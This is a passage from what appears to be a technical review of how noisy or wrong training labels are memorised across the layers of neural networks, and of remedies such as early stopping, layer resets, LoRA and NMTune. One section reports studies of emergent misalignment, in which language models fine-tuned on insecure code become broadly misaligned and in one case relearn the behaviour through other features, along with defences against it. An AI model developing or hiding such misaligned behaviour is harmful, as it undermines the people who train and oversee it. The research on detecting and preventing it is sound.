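In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) extended the layer tests to text, using 12 classification tasks that included sentiment, hate speech, topics and whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they changed 15% of the training labels and fine-tuned four small 12-layer models for 50 passes over the data, which was long enough for the models to memorise the wrong labels.

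Besides retraining, they used layer swapping. They fine-tuned a second copy of each model with the same random seed but the original labels, then copied a block of consecutive layers from it into the model that had memorised the wrong labels. They counted how many mislabelled training examples the resulting model no longer gave the wrong label. It made errors on only 0.3% of the clean examples on average. They repeated this for every block of consecutive layers, from a single layer to all 12.

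Because swapping replaces the weights, it can find a cause that CKA would miss. In the four-layer example above, it would identify layer 1.

Changing a single layer rarely undid the memorisation. Even when the researchers changed the most effective layer for each task and model, the hybrid usually lost less than 15% of the memorised labels. They looked more closely at the 12-layer OPT model on two tasks, film reviews and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. There, they had to change between 7 and 10 layers to undo the memorisation fully. The early layers mattered most for the sentence task, and the first and middle layers for the reviews. Across all the tasks, early layers generally mattered more than late ones, although late layers mattered slightly more for one hate-speech dataset.

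The hidden states of the mislabelled examples help explain this. In the first layers, these examples lay near others of their true class, but they moved layer by layer toward the class given by their wrong label. For some tasks, they had already crossed over to the wrong class by the middle of the model, so replacing the last six layers was too late to prevent it. In OPT, replacing the first six layers prevented this crossover in all 12 tasks, but replacing the last six prevented it in only a few.

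Dankers and Titov also tested their methods on models where they knew which layers held the memorisation. They trained these models so that the task with wrong labels could alter only two chosen layers, then used each method to identify those layers. Swapping and retraining were nearly always right, but probing ranked a correct layer first only a little over 60% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this control favours methods that replace whole layers. Still, in the main experiments probing placed memorisation later in the model than swapping and retraining did. Their probes looked for signs that an example was mislabelled, whereas the probes in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* looked for the correct answer, so the error may not carry over exactly. But these results are a reason to distrust conclusions that rest on probing alone.

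Early layers may not be as important in larger models. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, the middle layers mattered most and the lowest ones much less than in the small models. Later layers also contributed more to memorisation on tasks where models generalised better. A capable modern model fine-tuned on an easy task might therefore memorise in later layers than these small models did.

### Evidence for the late layers

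The clearest case of late memorisation comes from arithmetic. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the sums wrong. The model first learned to add, and for a time it gave the correct answer even to the problems whose training answers were wrong. It memorised the wrong answers only later. Early-stopping methods try to exploit this delay.

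Even after memorising the wrong answers, the model often computed the right ones before its last layer. The logit lens showed the correct first digit in the next-to-last layer for about half of the mislabelled sums. In the last layer, it almost always showed the wrong digit instead.

To test the cause, the researchers saved a version of the model from before it memorised anything and copied its activations into the final model, one layer at a time. They copied only the activations in the feed-forward part of each layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. In the higher layers, this removed much of the memorisation and left the ability to add intact. It had less effect in the lower layers. In one case, the model had memorised the wrong answer to 3536 + 4028, giving 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this error had an activation of 2.07 before memorisation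 and 0.18 afterwards. Its response to most other sums had barely changed.

A second task showed that late memorisation can still depend on early layers. An eight-layer model learned to answer questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" To answer correctly, it first has to identify the mentor. When the researchers erased the mentor's identity from the hidden states, the model also became much worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorised, even though recalling them does not logically require identifying the mentor. The effect was strongest at layer 2.

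In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) found evidence that the damage sits in the late layers of larger, pretrained models. They trained GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as which university the person attended. They also trained a second copy of each model on only one version of each biography. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the logit lens showed each copy's confidence in its answer rising until about layer 40. After that, confidence kept rising in the copy trained on one version but fell in the copy trained on conflicting biographies. The pattern was similar in the other three models.

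The researchers then copied the activations of one attention layer from the twin into the model with conflicting biographies, and checked whether its answer switched to the twin's version. The most effective layer was always among the last few. It switched 21% of answers in GPT-2 XL and 59 to 67% in the other models. In a similar test with real people and events, the rate ranged from 14 to 43%. Copying the activations of 30 attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) chosen from across the model worked better, switching 68 to 98% of answers about invented people. Most of these heads were also in late layers, so the evidence points to a late region of the model more than to any single layer.

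However, copying activations gives weaker evidence than copying weights about where the damage is stored. An activation from a clean twin reflects everything the twin's earlier layers have computed. In the four-layer example, copying the clean model's number after layer 4 would correct the third review, although only layer 1 had changed. Copying it after layer 1 would also work, so a fair test has to include early layers. Du and colleagues tested early layers in their small model. Pham and colleagues concentrated on attention in the later layers, because the logit lens had pointed there, and did not test the feed-forward parts, which earlier research had linked to the recall of facts.

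### Memorised answers and lost accuracy

Most of these tests measure whether a model repeats wrong answers from its training data, but developers usually care more about how it handles new examples. The addition model in *Reason to Rote* reproduced nearly all its wrong training answers and still solved almost every new problem correctly. The layers that hold memorised answers may therefore not be the ones that lower test accuracy.

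A direct test would start with a badly damaged model, such as the Qwen2 model whose accuracy on reviews fell to 57.7%. Researchers could swap its layers with those of the same model trained on clean data, one block at a time, and measure accuracy on new reviews after each swap. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared only the two models' hidden states, attention and answers.

Even if we knew which layers were damaged, we might not know which to train or protect. Asiaee chose which blocks of Pythia-410M would receive LoRA corrections based on which components carried the benefit of clean fine-tuning, keeping the number of trainable weights fixed. On mathematics problems, the chosen blocks did slightly worse than randomly picked ones (an average loss of 1.31 against 1.28), and spreading the same number of weights over all the blocks did best (1.23). On two other tasks, the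 chosen blocks did slightly better than random ones, but the difference was within the variation between runs. The selection used only attention-head scores, although feed-forward blocks carried much of the effect, so a better selection might have helped more. Finding out whether it helps to restrain the late layers requires experiments that train models that way.

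## Does training the late layers less, or resetting them, help?

Several experiments have trained late layers for less time, reset them, or retrained them on trusted data, with mixed results. Most used image classifiers. Training the late layers for less time raised accuracy by a few points in one set of experiments, although a change of optimiser may explain part of the gain. Resetting a single late layer restored most of the lost accuracy in one study but hardly affected memorisation in another. Two studies of language models that generate text suggest that restraint during training can help, but neither targeted the late layers specifically.

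### Why stopping early helps

Early stopping means ending training before the model has memorised the wrong labels. It relies on networks learning the common pattern first. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, derived why this tends to happen. Suppose the last layer of a classifier multiplies each feature f by a weight w(c, f) to help compute the score for class c. A new network gives every class about the same probability, and training then changes the weight roughly in proportion to

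average over all examples of y(c) · (f − mean of f)

where y(c) is 1 if the example's label is c and 0 otherwise.

If 40 of 100 cat photographs in a ten-class dataset have wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine classes, then 60 examples link a feature such as whiskers to "cat", and only four or five link it to each other class. The network therefore first classifies nearly all the photographs as cats, including the mislabelled ones. Stephenson and colleagues observed this pattern in their networks. Once the network has fitted the correctly labelled photographs, its errors on those photographs shrink, so the 40 wrong labels contribute more of the gradient and the network starts to memorise them.

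*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer network trained on artificial data learns the true classes before it memorises noise. Each input has one patch that indicates the class and one patch of random noise. The network first assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Later it memorises the noise patches of some mislabelled examples, and its test error rises to at least half the fraction of labels flipped, or at least 10% when 20% of the labels in each class are flipped.

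The argument is weaker when the errors follow a rule. If all 40 wrong labels say "dog", whiskers appear with "cat" 60 times and with "dog" 40 times, so the evidence for the wrong label is nearly as strong as the evidence for the right one. Song, Kim and colleagues found in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2020) that a network memorised wrong labels sooner when each class had one specific wrong label (pair noise) than when the errors were spread evenly (symmetric noise). Early stopping is therefore unlikely to help much against consistent corruption such as reversed answers.

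A developer also has to know when to stop training. Song and colleagues tracked the share of memorised examples whose labels were right and the share of correctly labelled examples that the network had memorised. As training goes on, the first falls and the second rises, and they took the point where the two cross as the best time to stop. Finding that point exactly requires the true labels, so they tried two substitutes. One stops training when the error on a small clean validation set is lowest. The other requires a known contamination rate. If 40% of the labels are wrong, training stops when the network's predictions differ from 40% of the given labels. The validation method worked better, because networks memorise some wrong labels before they have learned all the right ones.

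### Progressive early stopping

Early stopping normally ends training for the whole network at once. In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) argued that late layers should stop training sooner because wrong labels affect them earlier and more severely.

To measure this, they trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels for varying numbers of epochs (passes over the data). They then froze the network up to layer 9 or layer 17, reset the later layers, and trained those on clean labels. They used the resulting test accuracy to judge how useful the frozen layers were. For the final layer, they used the accuracy of the whole network. The later the layer, the sooner accuracy peaked and the more it fell afterwards.

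This measure tends to make late layers look worse. A network frozen up to layer 17 keeps all the damage in the first nine layers and has almost no layers left to compensate for it. Accuracy would probably fall more at later layers even if the wrong labels had affected every layer equally.

Their method, progressive early stopping, works as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. Train the whole network on the noisy data for 25 epochs.
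2. Freeze everything before the last block of layers. Reset that block and the final layer, and train them on the same noisy data for 7 epochs.
3. Freeze the last block too. Reset the final layer and train it for 5 epochs.

The method does not require knowing which labels are wrong, and it adds little training time. The table compares its test accuracy with that of the same network after the first 25 epochs, which served as ordinary early stopping. In instance-dependent noise, the chance that a label is wrong depends on the image. The last column shows results for the same kind of network trained in the standard way, taken from a separate comparison in the paper.

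| Label noise | Early stopping | Progressive early stopping | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 82.6 | 85.9 | 84.0 |
| 50% symmetric | 70.8 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| 45% pair | 60.6 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| 20% instance-dependent | 84.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| 40% instance-dependent | 74.7 | 77.1 | 77.0 |

The progressive method gained 1.8 to 5.1 points over early stopping. The gain was smallest for pair noise, where it was well within the variation between runs. The method ranged from 0.9 points worse to 1.9 points better than standard training. The two sets of runs may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that stopping at 25 epochs was a weak baseline.

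The change of optimiser and learning rate is another possible explanation. Bai and colleagues used a high learning rate in the first stage, then switched to a different optimiser with a much lower rate for the 12 extra epochs. Lowering the learning rate often raises accuracy by itself. A fairer test would train all the layers for those extra epochs at the low rate, without resetting any.

The paper also reports much higher scores, such as 92.4% with 20% symmetric noise, but these come from a longer procedure that continues training on the examples whose labels match the network's predictions. The layer schedule therefore accounts for only part of the improvement. All these comparisons use noisy labels, so they do not show how much the schedule would lower accuracy when the labels are clean.

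The method would also need to change before anyone could use it on a pretrained language model. Bai and colleagues reset layers to random weights, which erased only 25 epochs of learning on CIFAR-10. Doing the same to a language model would erase part of its pretraining. The natural alternative is to reset the late layers to their pretrained weights.

### Returning layers to an earlier state

Stephenson and colleagues reset layers after training instead of during it. They trained VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three linear ones, for 1,000 epochs on photographs in 100 classes, with some of the labels shuffled. They saved copies of the model during training, then rewound one layer at a time to an earlier version. When they rewound only the last convolutional layer and left the three linear layers after it unchanged, test accuracy reached more than 90% of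 the best that early stopping had achieved.

This result is some of the strongest evidence for the late-layer idea, but the method is less useful as a remedy, because anyone who has saved earlier copies of the network can use the best one, which was more accurate than the repaired network.

Maini and colleagues got a different result from a similar experiment. Their networks reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels until epoch 30 of 50. When they replaced one of the finished network's final layers with a version saved before epoch 30, the network still reproduced most of the wrong labels. The depth of the most important layers also varied across the three architectures they tried. They warn that rewinding or strongly restraining only a few layers may work poorly.

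Stephenson and colleagues reported accuracy on new images, while Maini and colleagues counted the wrong training labels that the network still reproduced, so a network could improve on the first measure without changing much on the second. The two studies also differed in architecture, amount of noise and length of training. Rewinding one late layer would probably not fully undo memorisation in text classifiers, where Dankers and Titov had to replace 7 to 10 of 12 layers to do so.

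### Retraining only the last layer

Late layers can also be retrained on a small set of trusted examples, but this can work only if the earlier layers still carry the right information. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives some reason to think they do, because in networks trained on wrong labels, the outputs of individual layers could still be used to predict the true labels well.

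The best-known version of this method addresses unbalanced data with correct labels, rather than corrupted data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied classifiers that rely on misleading clues. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can do well by using the background, but it then fails on a waterbird in a forest.

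The researchers first trained each network normally, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small held-out set in which every combination of class and misleading clue was equally common. The table shows test accuracy before and after the replacement. The "worst group" is the combination with the lowest accuracy.

| Task | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
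| Hair colour | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| Relation between two sentences | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The method worked because the earlier layers had learned the relevant features. A network that scored 73.8% on the worst group of bird photographs scored 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The last layer had given the background too much weight. The method lowered average accuracy by up to 4.9 points.

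Wrong labels may do damage that a new last layer cannot repair. In some of Dankers and Titov's text classifiers, the middle layers already grouped mislabelled examples with the wrong class. A new last layer would also be harder to train in a language model. A classifier's last layer only has to choose between a few classes, but GPT-2 small's output layer has about 38 million weights, which the model also uses to turn input tokens into vectors. A small trusted set could not retrain all of them from scratch.

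### Choosing layers by the kind of change

The best layers to train may depend on how the new data differs. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted trained image classifiers to new conditions using small sets of correctly labelled examples. They trained one block of layers at a time and froze the rest.

When the new images were blurred or otherwise degraded, training only the first block worked best, beating full fine-tuning by almost 3 points on average. Training a middle block worked best when the classes contained new kinds of object, and training the last layer worked best when the relation between features and labels changed. In one test of this last kind, the researchers reversed the numbering of the ten classes, so the network had to keep its features and learn only how the old labels matched the new ones.

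Training the wrong layers could lose most of the benefit of fine-tuning. On medical images from a new hospital, a vision transformer scored 86.2% without fine-tuning and 92.3% with all layers fine-tuned. Training only the first, embedding layer gave 95.6%, while training only the last three layers gave 87.5%. On satellite images the order was reversed, with 44.9% for the last three layers, 38.9% for all layers and 36.0% for the embedding layer.

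By analogy, garbled inputs might mostly change the early layers and wrong labels the late ones, so a developer would freeze different layers in each case. But Lee and colleagues were helping networks learn from good data, while protecting a model means stopping it from learning from bad data. Random label errors also differ from renumbered classes, which the last layer can learn by changing which label goes with which features. To fit a random error, the last layer needs features that distinguish that example from similar ones, and earlier layers supply those.

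### LoRA as a limit on memorisation

Because LoRA trains so few parameters, it may have less capacity to memorise errors. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) tested this in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, using the language model BERT as a text classifier. The tasks were rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale and sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. They reported the best accuracy during training and the average over the last few epochs.

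| Task and label noise | Full fine-tuning, best | Full fine-tuning, last epochs | LoRA, best | LoRA, last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 60% symmetric | 47.9 | 35.5 | 48.2 | 46.1 |
| Bank questions, 60% symmetric | 78.2 | 58.5 | 81.9 | 77.5 |
| Bank questions, 40% asymmetric | 66.9 | 54.6 | 64.5 | 61.8 |

LoRA mostly prevented the decline that came after the best epoch. On the reviews, its recovery fraction was 0.59 for the last epochs but only 0.05 for the best one. A developer with a clean validation set could get nearly the same result by stopping full fine-tuning at the right time. For a developer without one, LoRA reduces the harm from stopping at the wrong time. In a short training run, there may be little decline to prevent, which could explain why LoRA gave no advantage in the GPT-2 experiment.

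In these tests, LoRA scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning on clean data, by 0.1 to 0.2 points. With noisy labels, however, it learned the correctly labelled examples less well than it did without the noise. This weakness was clearer with asymmetric noise, in which the errors favour particular wrong classes. Full fine-tuning then had the higher best score on the bank questions at all three noise rates tested.

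Kim and colleagues' method, CleaR, tried to direct LoRA's limited capacity toward correctly labeled examples. It uses each example's loss to estimate how likely its label is to be right. The more likely the label is to be right, the higher the probability that each layer applies the LoRA correction to that example. With 60% noise on the bank questions, this raised LoRA's best score from 81.9 to 84.2 and its average over the last epochs from 77.5 to 83.5. Each example's probability was the same at every layer, so the experiment does not show whether protecting only the late layers would have been enough.

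Whether LoRA's resistance comes from a lack of capacity is less clear. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, argues that a rank-r correction to a d by k matrix has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, and cannot fit every possible set of labels once there are more examples than that. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, the limit is 65,472 examples. But correcting two such matrices in each of 32 layers gives about 4.2 million degrees of freedom, far more than the number of examples in most fine-tuning sets. In Steele's tests on a small model, adapters of rank 32 and 64 came close to fitting all the training labels even when 40% were wrong, while those of rank 2 and 4 did not. A developer who wants this protection may therefore need a very low rank.

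### Language models that generate text

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested early stopping on models from four families, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The researchers fine-tuned the models to write insecure code, which can lead to emergent misalignment. For each model, they looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly more misaligned than a copy of the model trained on secure code. This checkpoint usually came between steps 8 and 24 of 40, and on average the models had learned 93% of the task by the time misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early could avoid the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

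However, early stopping kept the harm from spreading to other subjects, but the models still learned to write insecure code. The whole training set taught that behaviour, so the models had no majority of good examples to learn first. The stopping rule also relied on a second model trained on secure code, which a developer unaware of the contamination would not have. That developer would have to test each saved copy for misalignment directly.

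Other methods restrain parts of the model during training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests penalties on hidden states, for example. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that control misaligned behaviour, then discourages the model from strengthening them. Across six fine-tuning subjects, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without lowering performance on the intended task. But the misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued long enough, and the researchers found signs that the model had begun to produce it through other features or layers. Similarly, a model with restrained late layers might learn the bad behaviour in its earlier layers.

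## Can reshaping a model's final features repair damage from noisy pretraining?

A developer who uses someone else's pretrained model inherits any errors in its pretraining data. They may have clean data for a new task but no way to repeat the pretraining. One proposal leaves the model unchanged and reshapes its final features, the hidden states just before the output. In the main experiments, this raised accuracy by about one percentage point. But models pretrained on clean data gained about as much as models pretrained on noisy data, so the method looks more like a better way to use frozen features than a way to repair damage from noise.

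### Pretraining with controlled noise

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the harm by pretraining copies of ResNet-50, an image network, on two datasets with 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% noise. They replaced labels with random wrong ones in ImageNet-1K, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and swapped captions between images in YFCC15M, a collection of captioned images. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its final features for each new task, a procedure called linear probing.

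In the in-domain tests, the training and test images for the new task came from the same source. In the out-of-domain tests, they came from different sources, such as photographs for training the classifier and sketches or clip art for testing it.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.0% without noise to 79.2% at 5% noise and 73.1% at 30%. Accuracy on the unfamiliar tests also fell steadily, but on the familiar tests it rose slightly at 5 or 10% noise before falling. *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a vision transformer, and a similar one when the noisy ResNet-50 networks were used to locate objects in images. The benefit of slight noise was tiny compared with the damage from heavy noise. One detector, RetinaNet, had an average precision of 38.3 with the clean network, 38.4 with 5% noise and 37.0 with 30%.

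The 2024 experiments also show that ordinary fine-tuning can undo some of the damage. The performance gap between vision transformers pretrained on clean and noisy data was smaller with LoRA than with linear probing, and smaller still when the researchers trained all the weights. Full fine-tuning nearly closed the gap for ResNet-50 but left a substantial one for the transformer. A developer who has the weights and enough clean data may therefore be able to repair some of the damage without a special method.

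### What noise does to the features

Chen and colleagues explain these results with singular values. The final features form a matrix F, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the examples have the largest coordinates overall. The singular value σ for a direction is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates along it.

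Suppose four images are each described by two features. Matrix A has rows (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first feature might separate animals from vehicles, and the second might capture a finer detail. The two columns are perpendicular, so the singular values are their lengths, √36 = 6 and √4 = 2. Matrix B has rows (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), and both its singular values are 4.

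Let p(i) be each singular value's share of their total. The researchers used two measures:

singular value entropy = −Σ p(i) · ln p(i)

largest singular value ratio = −ln p(1)

The entropy is higher when the singular values are more equal. Despite its name, the ratio also rises when the largest singular value becomes less dominant.

| Matrix | Singular values | Shares | Entropy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
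| A | 6, 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| B | 4, 4 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Pretraining noise moved the features toward B, shrinking the largest singular value and making the others more equal. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network needs extra directions to fit wrong labels. A few of these may help a new classifier tell new classes apart, which would explain the gain at 5% noise. With more noise, more of the directions encode chance patterns in the wrong labels. Chen and colleagues link the largest singular value to patterns that carry over to new kinds of image, so its decline would explain the losses on unfamiliar tests.

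This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. The entropy also kept rising after accuracy on the familiar tests started to fall, so it does not measure whether the extra directions are useful.

### How NMTune works

Chen and colleagues' method, NMTune (noisy model tuning), keeps the pretrained network frozen, as last-layer retraining does. It adds a small two-layer network, called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which turns the old features F into new features Z. A linear classifier then uses Z. Training on the clean task data minimises

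L = L(task) + 0.01 · [L(MSE) + L(COV) + L(SVD)]

where L(task) is the ordinary classification loss. The other three terms are:

- **Consistency:** L(MSE) = ‖F/‖F‖ − Z/‖Z‖‖². This keeps the new features close to the old ones, apart from their overall scale, so that the MLP does not discard what the model learned in pretraining.
- **Covariance:** L(COV) = (1/D) · Σ C(i, j)² over all pairs i ≠ j, where D is the number of features and C(i, j) is the covariance of features i and j in Z. This discourages different features from carrying the same information.
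- **Dominant singular value:** L(SVD) = −σ(1)/Σσ(i). This rewards a larger share for the largest singular value.

Together, the last two terms favour features that do not repeat one another but still have one strong direction, although the covariance term spreads information over more dimensions while the singular value term concentrates it. If both columns of a small matrix were (3, 3, −3, −3), the second feature would add nothing, and the covariance would be 12 and the covariance term 144. In A and B the columns are uncorrelated, so the covariance term is zero for both. The singular value term is −0.75 for A and −0.5 for B, so it favours A.

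For models that a developer can modify, the 2024 paper applies the same three terms to features adjusted by LoRA, without the extra MLP.

### Gains with and without noise

Any improvement could come partly from the MLP itself, so Chen and colleagues also trained the same MLP without the three terms. The table gives average accuracy on the 14 familiar image tasks.

| Pretraining data | Noise | Plain MLP | NMTune | Gain |
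|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0% | 73.96 | 75.06 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet-1K | 5% | 73.97 | 74.87 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-1K | 10% | 73.13 | 74.27 | 1.14 |
| YFCC15M | 0% | 66.11 | 67.34 | 1.23 |
| YFCC15M | 5% | 66.19 | 67.44 | 1.25 |
| YFCC15M | 10% | 65.93 | 66.95 | 1.02 |

NMTune helped the clean models here too, so the recovery fraction R is misleading. With 10% noise in ImageNet, the clean model led by 0.83 points when both models used the plain MLP, and by 0.79 points when both used NMTune. R is nevertheless 1.14/0.83, or about 1.4, which would mean that NMTune had repaired more than all the damage. For YFCC15M, the gap grew from 0.18 to 0.39 points. The researchers also report that NMTune performed better overall than linear probing and the plain MLP in tests with up to 30% noise.

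The covariance term seems to account for most of the improvement on familiar tasks. Used alone, it raised the clean ImageNet model's accuracy from 73.96% to 74.41%. The singular value term alone lowered it to 72.21%, but that term is meant mainly for unfamiliar tests, which this comparison did not include.

Chen and colleagues then tried NMTune on widely used models, including four language models. The familiar language tasks came from GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The unfamiliar ones used similar questions from other sources. The table shows NMTune's gain in points over each alternative.

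| Model | Familiar, over linear probing | Familiar, over plain MLP | Unfamiliar, over linear probing | Unfamiliar, over plain MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five image models | 0.6 to 2.3 | 0.8 to 1.7 | 1.5 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| BERT-L | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa-L | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| text-ada-002 | 9.0 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 2.2 |

The large gains for text-ada-002, a model available only through OpenAI's API, came mostly from adding an MLP. For RoBERTa-L and GPT-2, about half of NMTune's gain over the plain MLP on unfamiliar tasks came from one of the eight tasks. Nobody knows how noisy these models' pretraining data were, and there are no clean versions to compare them with. The results therefore show that NMTune can improve a frozen model's performance, but not that it removes the effects of noise.

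NMTune is also a poor defence when the task data are badly contaminated. In tests with up to 50% of task labels wrong, it generally beat linear probing when less than 40% were wrong but fell behind at higher rates. A likely reason is that an MLP can memorise more wrong labels than a linear classifier, and none of the three terms distinguishes right labels from wrong ones.

### Random text in a language model's pretraining data

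In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models the size of GPT-2 small on web text in which 1, 5 or 20% of the data was random tokens, to imitate pages garbled by decoding errors. Even 20% noise raised the loss on clean text by only about 1%. Linear classifiers trained on the models' final features averaged between 71.1% and 71.3% accuracy across four text tasks at every noise rate, including zero, so there was almost no damage to repair.

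The method adds artificial noise to the final features and penalises any difference between the gradients for the original and disturbed features, which makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes. It raised the linear classifier's accuracy by 0.7 points for the clean model but only about 0.2 points for the model pretrained with 20% noise. Like NMTune, it helped even when there was no pretraining noise to remove.

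A more regular kind of noise did some harm. In one run, the researchers drew the noise tokens from a bell curve, so about 95% came from 2,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This model predicted clean text better than the one with 5% random tokens, but its linear classifiers averaged only 69.8%. The new method raised the average to 70.7%, a recovery fraction of about 0.64. Replacing the linear classifier with a plain MLP raised it to 71.1%, about the same as for the clean model, so the features still contained the information but a linear classifier could not fully use it.

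### NoiseFiT

Other methods disturb hidden states inside the model during fine-tuning, in the hope that it will learn patterns that survive small changes. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, propose one called NoiseFiT. It chooses where to add noise by comparing a normal forward pass with several noisy ones. For each layer, it computes

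SNR = (average size of the normal activations) / (average change caused by the noise)

where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. If a layer's activations have an average size of 2 and the noise changes them by 0.1 on average, its SNR is 20. If the noise changes them by 0.5, its SNR is 4. NoiseFiT then adds noise to a fixed number of layers, usually three, with either the highest or the lowest SNR. The rule ignores depth, so it may choose early or late layers.

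The method scales the noise to the spread of each hidden state and to the model's uncertainty about the next token. The loss trains the model to predict the training answer when no noise is added, and to make similar predictions with and without noise and across two separate noisy passes.

Khadangi and colleagues did not test NoiseFiT on contaminated data. They fine-tuned models on 832 simple questions and answers that another model had written, then measured how often the fine-tuned models avoided false or invented answers on 208 similar prompts. Higher scores are better, and the last column gives the range over four noise settings.

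| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | NoiseFiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.6 | 54.0 | 52.4 to 55.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 66.4 | 65.6 to 70.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50.6 | 47.6 | 43.8 to 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.4 | 28.8 | 30.2 to 36.6 |

Qwen was the only model for which all four settings beat ordinary fine-tuning. Picking the best setting after seeing the test scores exaggerates the benefit. These four models did best with noise in the layers with the highest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), while the larger Mistral-7B did best with noise in the lowest-SNR layers, so SNR is not a reliable guide for choosing layers. Ordinary fine-tuning also had neither the noise nor the extra loss terms, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

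### Learning from the Undesirable

Nam, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, disturb the model in a chosen direction instead of a random one. Each training step works as follows:

1. Make an auxiliary copy of the model by adding a small LoRA correction to every layer.
2. Take one gradient step on the corrections that raises the loss on the training answers, making the copy worse at the task.
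3. Run the same examples through the original and the copy, and compare their hidden states at each layer.
4. Update the original to lower the usual training loss plus λ times the mean squared distance between the two sets of hidden states.

The penalty encourages hidden states that change little when the weights move in a direction that raises the training loss. With contaminated data, moving in that direction may improve the model. If the training answer says that Australia's capital is Sydney, raising the loss makes Sydney less likely. The penalty might also make the model less sensitive to the opposite change, which would teach it the wrong answer, so the overall effect is hard to predict without a test.

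Nam and colleagues' main experiments used ordinary data. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with their method on school mathematics problems, averaged 54.2% on three mathematics tests, compared with 51.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 53.4% for NEFTune, an older method that adds random noise to the input vectors. The new method took about three times as long per step as ordinary fine-tuning, and its results depended on λ. With λ at 0.1 or 1 instead of 5, the mathematics score was 48.1%, worse than with no penalty. On science questions, *Learning from the Undesirable* (2025), an extended version of the paper, reports a reasoning score of 80.5% for the same model, slightly below the 80.8% from ordinary fine-tuning.

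In further training runs on the mathematics problems, the researchers applied the penalty to only some layers. These runs provide one of the few direct comparisons of early and late layers in a modern language model, although the data were not contaminated.

| Layers with the penalty | Mathematics | Knowledge | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 44.1 |
| Early (1–11) | 53.6 | 73.3 | 65.5 | 44.4 |
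| Middle (12–22) | 53.3 | 73.3 | 65.6 | 44.1 |
| Late (23–32) | 53.6 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 45.7 |
| All | 54.2 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 45.7 |

Penalising only the late layers was no better for mathematics than penalising only the early ones, and it slightly lowered the knowledge and reasoning scores. It raised the helpfulness score, which comes from tests of truthfulness and recognising hateful text. The differences are small enough that repeated runs might change the ranking.

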